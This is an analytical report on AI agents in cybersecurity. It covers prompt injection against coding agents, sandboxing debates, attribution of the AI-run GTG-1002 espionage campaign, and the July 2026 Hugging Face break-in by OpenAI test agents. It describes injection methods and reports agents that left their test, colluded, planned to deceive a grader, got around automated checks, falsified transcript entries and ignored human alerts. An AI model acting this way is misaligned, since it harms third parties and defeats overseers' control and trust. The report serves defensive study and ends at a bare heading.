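In June 2026 Tenet Security reported a similar attack, which it called "agentjacking". *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how an outsider can submit false error reports containing commands to Sentry, a service that developers use to track faults. Coding agents that read the reports ran the commands 85% of the time. Tenet confirmed the weakness at more than 100 real targets and counted 2,388 exposed organisations. It sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming figures.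 But its tests included Claude Code and Codex, which suggests that the low rates for Claude in Shah's study do not hold in every setting.

### The dispute over adopting defensive agents

A month before Friendly Fire, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to expand federal programmes that enhance "AI-enabled defensive tools". It also directed the agency to help states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

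In a policy brief, the AI Now Institute advises governments against using AI agents in cyber-defence, national security or critical infrastructure, because it believes no update to a model can fix its weakness to prompt injection. The researchers would not let an agent read untrusted material if it can run arbitrary code, if it can reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. The last condition would exclude most AI triage in a security operations centre, as well as agents like those they attacked.

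Friendly Fire supports the advice about running code much better than it supports the wider ban. The executive order covers many kinds of AI-based defence, and some, such as classifiers that score files, cannot be made to run code by text in its documentation. The order does not require any hospital to use an agent, but it sets no limits on what agents may do, and a rural hospital probably has few people who could isolate one properly. The AI Now Institute also calls AI's benefits to attackers unproven. That claim was already hard to defend in July 2026, after the largely AI-run espionage campaign of September 2025.

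Anthropic and OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared. But Anthropic had set out its general position in May, in *How we contain Claude across products*. There it acknowledges that protection within the model "will never be 100% effective" and mentions a misleading documentation file as a danger. Like David C, Anthropic recommends limiting what the agent can reach. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request, and Claude sent out access credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network connections would have reliably prevented this.

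A sandbox, like the ones analysts use for malware, can impose such restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with unrestricted use of either could get around the limit on the other. OpenAI also recommends sandboxing in its documentation, as the AI Now Institute acknowledges. Milanov and Khlaaf object that sandboxes have flaws too, including two found in Claude Code's this year. However, they did not demonstrate a sandbox escape, and an attack that needs a second flaw is harder to carry out.

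Isolation also makes agents harder for defenders to monitor. Anthropic's customers found that their EDR software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine containing one of Anthropic's agents. Anthropic lets administrators collect the agent's logs afterwards, but admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who agreed that retraining cannot remove the weakness but rejected the conclusion that AI is unsuitable for defence. He blamed the common practice of giving one agent untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. A company could instead let one agent read the code and have a separate, isolated system run any tests.

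The AI Now Institute and Anthropic agree that asking a person to approve each command works poorly. The AI Now Institute argues that people get tired and trust the machine too much, so human oversight cannot make the agents safe. Anthropic also has evidence of this weakness, but concludes that software should do most of the approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

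Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. None of 720 attempts (72 scenarios, each run ten times) succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of possible attacks, no successes in 72 would only rule out a success rate above about 4%. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so the test shows little about how much the approval classifier adds. Friendly Fire had worked against Sonnet 5, but Anthropic's article does not mention that attack. Trajectory Labs used a newer version of Claude Code and different scenarios.

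The independent developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant human approval but wanted more outside confirmation. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a project's instructions include a malicious package as a normal step in testing. Less than three weeks later, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the configuration. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the earlier result of zero did not cover every attack.

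In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review important changes to working systems.

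### Justified and manufactured distrust

Friendly Fire gives organisations a good reason to distrust setups in which an agent reads a stranger's code and can run commands on a valuable computer. Milanov and Khlaaf named the versions they tested, informed both companies and released a harmless copy for others to check. An adversary who wanted to manufacture distrust would more likely have hidden its identity or spread claims well beyond the evidence.

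A real flaw would make such a campaign easier. An adversary could repeat a true finding about coding agents as though it applied to all AI-based defence. It could also plant misleading material in popular libraries to make agents do conspicuous damage instead of quietly stealing passwords. The method would come from public research, and the damage would look like the work of vandals or ordinary criminals.

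No public evidence shows a state doing this, but one programmer did something similar on a small scale. The maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction telling AI agents to delete the project's tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code stopped at the instruction but other agents did not. The institute cites an Ars Technica headline describing the maintainer as "fed up with vibe coders" (people who let AI write their software). If that description is right, the maintainer wanted to punish people for using AI agents and perhaps discourage them. The target was AI programming rather than AI-based defence.

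Hackerbot-claw also told the AI reviewer to make an unauthorised change that would have announced the prompt injection's success. Such publicity would not have helped a thief. But hackerbot-claw defaced Trivy's repository too, where it had not deceived an AI, so its operator was probably showing off in general rather than campaigning against AI reviewers. Such a campaign would more likely have concentrated on projects that used them.

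Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives ten malicious library updates a year. Its AI agent catches eight, saving $50,000 each time, or $400,000 a year. Once a year, misleading material makes the agent run an attacker's program. This costs $500,000 if the agent works on a developer's computer that holds the company's access keys, which leaves the company $100,000 a year worse off than it would be without the agent. If the agent works on an isolated machine with no keys, the attack costs $5,000, and the agent is worth $395,000 a year before the cost of isolation.

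If an adversary frightened this company into abandoning an isolated agent, eight more malicious updates would get through each year. But if the company dismissed Friendly Fire as propaganda and left the agent on the developer's computer, the adversary could exploit the flaw. The AI Now Institute's advice would therefore help a company that cannot isolate its agents and harm one that can, even though the researchers are describing a real weakness and do not want to help attackers.

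## The AI-run espionage campaign of September 2025 and how its sponsor was inferred

In September 2025 a group of hackers deceived an AI agent they were running themselves, unlike the outsiders who tried to deceive AI code reviewers working for somebody else. They told Claude Code that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and it broke into other organisations' networks for them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Because Claude had done most of the work, investigators had unusually few human actions from which to infer who had ordered the intrusions and why.

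### How investigators ordinarily infer a motive

Investigators usually begin with the victims. An intruder who targets embassies and drone manufacturers probably wants intelligence. Money is the more likely motive if the intruder attacks any company with an unpatched server. The stolen data narrows the possibilities, because a spy has more use for a diplomat's mailbox than for payment-card numbers, and the reverse is true of a thief. Investigators also consider what the intruder didn't do. Someone who controls a company's whole network and copies its designs, but doesn't encrypt any files or demand a ransom, is unlikely to be an extortionist.

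Other clues mainly help identify the intruder. Analysts compare the intruder's tools and habits (known as tactics, techniques and procedures) with those of earlier groups. MITRE ATT&CK is the best-known catalogue of these habits. Working hours and holidays can suggest which country the intruder works from. Rented servers and domain names can connect one intrusion to another, as when SentinelOne traced the probing of its own servers.

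OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) combines such clues to infer a sponsor. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American think tanks and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI inferred that the users were serving Chinese intelligence needs. The language and the interest in semiconductors are weak evidence on their own, because many people write in Chinese and several kinds of attacker might want semiconductor secrets. A more specific clue was that somebody had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of the accounts.

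In a conventional intrusion, a person makes all the choices behind these clues, including the order of the commands. An AI agent can write the code, choose each command and work through the night, but a person still has to want a particular organisation's data, open an account and pay for servers.

### What the hackers did and what Claude did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them.

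The hackers had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude used ordinary security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The hackers had connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to other software.

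After a person entered a target's name, Claude mapped the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and waited for approval to attack. People also decided whether Claude could use stolen passwords to move further into the network, and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, the times were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example belong together, and so do the longest, people accounted for about 3–5% of the working time.

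Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign, based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. It also wrote there that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

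The estimate leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without the system.

Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims. Investigators have to check them too, because Claude's note of a successful theft does not prove that the theft happened.

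### The evidence for a Chinese sponsor

Anthropic said it was highly confident that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report did not explain why. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what Anthropic would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

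The working hours are weak evidence of a sponsor. They suggest that the hackers had regular jobs, but a private security company in China would keep much the same hours as a ministry. The targets are better evidence, although many governments would like to read the files of large technology companies. The attribution therefore depends mostly on the overlap with earlier Chinese operations. That overlap could be strong evidence if the group had used a server that only one state-sponsored team controlled, but much weaker if it had rented the server from a supplier with many customers. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to tell which is closer to the truth.

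The evidence of an espionage motive is easier to assess. The hackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and Anthropic found signs that they passed continuing access to other teams once they had collected what they wanted. Criminals also pass on access, usually by selling it, but they would have less reason to sort data by its intelligence value. Anthropic mentions no ransom demand or destruction of files. Espionage is therefore the most likely motive, and this conclusion does not depend on the attribution to China.

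### What critics said was missing

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as server addresses and file fingerprints that organisations can search for in their own records. Without them, a company could not find out whether the same group had attacked it. American and allied government agencies had recently included such details in a joint warning about other Chinese espionage.

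According to SC Media, investigators who blame a state for a major incident often also offer confirmation from a third party or a government. One security consultant complained in The Stack, a technology news site, that Anthropic had not given "a single IOC [indicator of compromise] or attribution hint". In response to the wider criticism, Klein said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. That would help some defenders, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's judgement. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign describes the group more cautiously than Anthropic does, as a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

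Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. That motive might lead a company to exaggerate what its model can do, but it gives the company little reason to name the wrong country. Anthropic also described Claude's failures, which a company trying only to frighten people might have left out.

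Several critics asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose provider was likely to catch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, concluded that they "did want to be seen" and were showing Washington what they could do. If so, the motive was partly political messaging.

The evidence for this is thin. The hackers delayed their discovery by dividing up the work and lying to Claude, and nobody has reported that they tried to publicise the campaign. Klein had also seen other attackers use Claude in the preceding months, so the choice of model was not unusual. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, offers a simpler reading, that the campaign looked like an experiment in how AI could support the Ministry of State Security. Such an experiment could attract attention even if nobody intended it to. Even if Saade is right, a government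 that sends a message through an espionage campaign can't be sure its rival will understand it, for the reasons Buchanan and Hoffman gave.

### What a model provider can see

A victim sees activity on its own network, such as login attempts, commands and perhaps the copying of files. The company that runs the model can see the attacker's side of the operation, including the account's registration details, the false story the hackers told the model, the instructions they gave it, and the names of targets they failed to enter. If the hackers ask the model to sort the stolen data, the company also learns what they consider valuable.

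The activity that OpenAI found overlapped with that of a group that the security company Volexity had been studying. Unlike OpenAI, Volexity could not read the requests sent to the model, so it had to infer the use of AI from the group's emails and malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes emails that mixed English, Mandarin and German, and malware archives that contained Buddhist chants and pornographic videos for no apparent reason. Volexity had high confidence that a language model was involved but acknowledged that no single clue could prove it.

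A provider can sometimes identify the people too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates studying computing in Hunan province, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group's AI agents searched for flaws in a major intrusion-detection product and found several previously unreported ones.

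Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and part of it collected public military documents of interest to the Chinese state. But the operators did their hands-on hacking against victims in China, which is hard to explain as work for Chinese intelligence. They could have been practising, building a reputation with employers, or collecting security flaws to sell. Anthropic knew who two of the operators were and what they had asked Claude to do, yet its evidence fits several motives.

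A provider also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI saw its users research how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not tell whether they did it. Nobody has a central record of what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. An attacker can also steal a paying customer's access key, which makes the customer look responsible. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations, which mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' real owners.

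### An experiment with imitated groups

In June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested in *Synthetic APTs* whether AI agents could reproduce the habits of known hackers. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and APT44, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable and patient group of intruders.) They based each set of instructions on the group's page in MITRE ATT&CK.

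Each imitated group attacked two simulated networks, one resembling a company's and the other a military exercise. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack. The researchers repeated the attacks with a second defender model, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each. The attackers took over 2 to 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network. They made almost no progress on the military network, which had barriers between its parts.

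Balassone and colleagues then compared the techniques used on the company network with the official profiles. For APT29, 33 of 41 observed techniques (80%) appeared in the real group's profile. For Lazarus, the figure was 21 of 38 (55%). The other three groups fell between them.

Those percentages measure precision, the share of the agent's behaviour that fits the profile, not how much of the profile the agent reproduced. An impostor who uses eight techniques, six of them from a list of forty, has a precision of 75% but has copied only 15% of the list. Across the experiment, the agents used between 4% and 34% of the profile techniques that were possible on these networks.

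All five imitations also began the same way, by scanning the network, looking for running services and trying to guess passwords. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for monitoring computers, and used it to send commands. None of the group profiles included an instruction to do this. The imitations differed only later in an intrusion, in details such as how they stole passwords.

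Balassone and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that anyone with a capable model can now pass for a state's hackers, which would make it easy to blame another country for an attack. An analyst who saw only the beginning of these intrusions could not have told the imitated groups apart, but would also have had no reason to suspect Lazarus in particular. Analysts often recognise a real group by its custom malware, how it encrypts communications with its operators and how it covers its tracks, but the agents did none of these things. Many hackers also share techniques, so a 55% match with Lazarus would mean more if the same run matched the other four groups much less well.

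The study compared lists of techniques, a much easier test to pass than deceiving an experienced analyst who can examine the servers, malware and choice of victims. All the attacks used the same model, and those in the main experiment used a single framework, made by the company where several of the researchers work. A smaller test with a different framework reproduced the result for APT28 and APT29.

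### Signals that AI weakens

A skilled operation used to suggest a state or a large criminal organisation, because few others could employ enough experts to run many intrusions at once. In its 2026 report, Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The French-speaking activist, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, a higher rate than GTG-1002's handful out of thirty, though political parties' websites are probably easier to enter than large technology companies.

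*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each for risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of just 0.27 with the risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounted for only about 8% of its variation.

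Guru and colleagues measured how much harm AI might help an account cause, not whether a government was behind it. Their figures therefore show that skill is a poor predictor of harm, but only suggest that it has become a poor predictor of government sponsorship. They think GTG-1002 stood out because of how its framework linked the stages of an attack. That advantage may be temporary, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that publicly downloadable frameworks now reproduce much of it.

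Working hours were useful evidence about GTG-1002 because a person had to approve each important step, but they become less useful as attackers remove those approvals. GTG-10007 had thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule, and some of its other work continued while its operators were away. An AI provider may be able to separate a person's instructions from automated requests, but a victim sees only the resulting traffic.

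Style is also becoming less useful for identifying attackers. Uren describes SilkParasite, a group that the security company Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. The group had seven families of remote-control malware in several programming languages, and Bitdefender found signs that AI had helped to develop them. Two of the programs shared a general design although one was in Go and the other in C++, so Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI the same specification twice. The shared design helped to link the two programs when their code no longer could. Leftovers such as placeholder encryption keys can show that an attacker used AI, but they don't identify the attacker.

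A calculation with invented numbers shows how these losses affect an attribution. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, an investigator puts the odds that a state ordered an intrusion at 1 to 4. Each clue multiplies those odds by a ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if a state was responsible divided by the probability of seeing it if a state was not.

| Clue | Ratio when people do the hacking | Ratio when AI does most of it |
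|---|---|---|
| Skilled work | 4 | 1 |
| Office hours | 3 | 1.5 |
| Server used by a known state group | 10 | 10 |
| Resulting odds that a state ordered it | 30 to 1 (97%) | 3.75 to 1 (79%) |

In the AI case, the investigator depends much more on the server as evidence. If many unrelated customers turn out to have used it, and its ratio falls from 10 to 2, the probability drops to 43%, compared with 86% in the conventional case. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, which is seldom true of real clues.) This dependence on the server makes Anthropic's unpublished evidence about GTG-1002's infrastructure particularly important.

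### Signals that survive

Of the clues to an attack's sponsor, the choice of targets is the least affected by automation, because people still chose whom to attack in the operations Anthropic studied. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, automated most of its work. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. But the group's targets still made its interests clear. It scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and attacked several makers of drones and drone components.

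Investigators can infer less from an attacker's targets when software selects them. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys. As a result, many victims were simply companies that had left a key exposed. When attacks are cheap, a spy interested in one ministry could also have AI agents attack fifty unrelated companies as decoys, and an investigator might then mistake the operation for ordinary crime.

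An intruder's use of the stolen data is harder to disguise. GTG-20006 spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was designed. ShinyHunters' affiliates threatened to publish what they took unless the victims paid. A false ransom demand could hide espionage, but attackers still have to read the data if they want information, or collect the payment if they want money. Investigators often cannot see this happen. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic does not say what the other teams did with the access they received.

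Accounts and payments also leave evidence, since even an autonomous operation needs computing power, hosting and usually a model provider. *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) for the research organisation Carnegie Europe, recommends that governments cut attackers off from these services. The account and payment records could also help to identify who paid. Stolen keys weaken this evidence, as the French-speaking activist's campaign showed, but the attacker still has to connect from somewhere and send the results somewhere.

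An attacker's instructions to the model are the most direct evidence of what the attacker wants, provided that investigators don't take them literally. GTG-1002 told Claude that the work was defensive testing, but an authorised tester could produce a contract and would not normally sort a client's secrets by intelligence value or leave hidden access for another team. The order to collect particular data is therefore better evidence of the hackers' objective than the reason they gave for it, though the people typing may not know why their employer wants the data.

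Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that AI agents could also create false signals, choose their own targets or go further than their operators intended. A state would still be legally responsible for an operation it had deployed, but other governments would find it harder to prove what that state had ordered. Investigators did not face this problem with GTG-1002 because people had chosen the targets and approved the thefts. If no human had ordered an intrusion, there would be no such decisions to find.

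## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the search for a motive

No human ordered the intrusion that Hugging Face found in its systems in July 2026, though the company could not have known this at first. The published explanation changed twice in six weeks. On 16 July Hugging Face described an attack by AI agents of unknown origin. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had broken in during a security test to steal the test's answers. On 26 August outside researchers who studied the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked.

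### An unknown attacker

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with AI-based defence. Its AI triage separates real warnings from the daily noise in its security records, and the company writes that several of these warnings, taken together, revealed the break-in. The intruder had entered through the part of the platform that processes users' datasets, collected credentials and spread into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that people had been slower than the software that weekend.

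Staff then used AI agents to analyse the log of the intruder's actions, running them on an open-weight model because hosted models had refused the material. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from "decoy activity". Calling an action a decoy assumes that the intruder meant to mislead, but hundreds of agents working at once would also produce many repeated and pointless actions, which could look like decoys in a log. Hugging Face did not say which actions it classed as decoys.

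Hugging Face named neither a sponsor nor a motive on 16 July. It thought the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safety rules or used an open-weight model that had none. It wrote that the campaign matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been expecting, and reported the incident to law enforcement. The intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials but had apparently left public models and software packages alone, and the company mentioned no ransom demand. An investigator who started from the victim and the stolen data, as investigators usually do, would have suspected espionage.

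### Matching credentials

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had no sign at that point of a connection with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. The match suggested a link but did not prove one, because the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, and an unrelated attacker was unlikely to have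 left both.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the models had been told to hack but not to leave the test environment.

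In the announcement, OpenAI also gave a motive, writing that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) described Hugging Face's 23-page report on the incident, to which OpenAI contributed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets and, like OpenAI, that it had wanted answers to a cybersecurity test.

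The stolen material alone would not have proved this. The agents copied private files belonging to CyberGym, a related security benchmark, but they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and internal messaging, all of which a spy would want. The explanation changed more because of the discovery that the intruders had been taking a test than because of what they took.

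### Why the agents did not stop at the answers

On 26 August, two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one at the safety research organisation Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had been writing to each other on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

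Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs unintentionally can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they would have had no need to break into Hugging Face if they only wanted answers.

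The agents kept going because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. An agent with an impossible task could not honestly pass such a check, so they wanted to learn how the grader worked in order to deceive it. They hoped that Hugging Face might hold records of other models' attempts, with clues to the scoring.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

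More agents joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July than in any other hour. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined then. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
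| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table alone does little to help choose between the July and August explanations, because almost nine in ten agents were also interested in solutions or earlier attempts. When the AI then picked each agent's main reason, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but Wijk and colleagues warn that these two were often hard to tell apart. The better evidence is that the agents could already produce the flags. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete rather than wrong, and its August post still calls attempts to look up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident.

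### Reasoning, messages and actions

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion almost never learn what the intruder was thinking. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts containing the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. When they write that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something, they are summarising this text and the agent's actions. Their investigation does not depend on whether a model has desires in any fuller sense.

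Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of a model's motives, but a model could write one reason and act on another. The agents' reasoning is more believable in this case because they wrote openly about cheating and about doing things they considered unethical, which a model trying to look good would presumably have left out. It is also more believable because, although many agents planned to disguise their actions from the grader, a search of the transcripts found none planning to disguise their reasoning.

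The messages are weaker evidence of the sender's motive, because the sender usually wanted something from the reader. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tests, and pressed those who hesitated. At least one agent accidentally posted under another's name. But the messages show what the group was working on. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

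Actions can confirm or contradict what the agents wrote. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's servers might also run the programs the agents had to break into. It sent others to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. A spy would have had no reason to lose interest then, because so much private data was within reach. Activity later fell across the message board, but this is weaker evidence about motive, because many agents stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something external probably shut them down.

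Other actions don't fit an attempt to pass a test. Agents shared discoveries that did not benefit them, and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI concludes that agents adopted goals from one another. In its example, an agent had decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An investigator who knows an agent's original assignment therefore can't assume that the agent was still pursuing it days later.

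The agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task, and many wrote this down. A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack joined in. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Neither a simple misunderstanding of the assignment nor hostility to Hugging Face explains this behaviour.

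The agents also worked against security defences, and often reasoned about getting past automated checks at both companies, usually because a check had blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about avoiding detection by people. Neither these researchers nor the two companies report any agent that wanted to discredit Hugging Face's AI triage. In the terms used for human attackers, the objective was to get past a particular check, and the motive was to pass the test or help another agent pass it.

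### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues two days on its premises and later extended this to six, over three visits. They began with about 80 selected transcripts. By the second visit they had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity on the message board. The final set covers slightly more than 90%. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project, but it was usually the name of the coordinating agent that later lost interest in the attack. If they had stopped after two days, they would have understood much less about who was organising what.

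OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the findings. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private draft had more than a hundred, so the published version paraphrases many of them. OpenAI also removed some details of the research model's training that would have helped outsiders judge why the model behaved as it did. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

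The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

A more serious weakness is that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account may be too charitable. They caught several errors but expect that they missed others, and they had no time to check the classifications in the table carefully. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Hugging Face avoided the worst of this problem by luck, because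 the model it chose for its own analysis came from a different developer.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they would have been less likely to notice subtle ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

These weaknesses make the split between 60% and 30% quite uncertain. They matter much less for the broader conclusion that the agents were trying to pass a test, which the messages, the private benchmark files and OpenAI's separate analysis also support. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, since a model that cheats in a test sounds less alarming than one that attacks companies for its own reasons, but Hugging Face has no such interest and reached the same conclusion.

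### A calculation that leaves out the right answer

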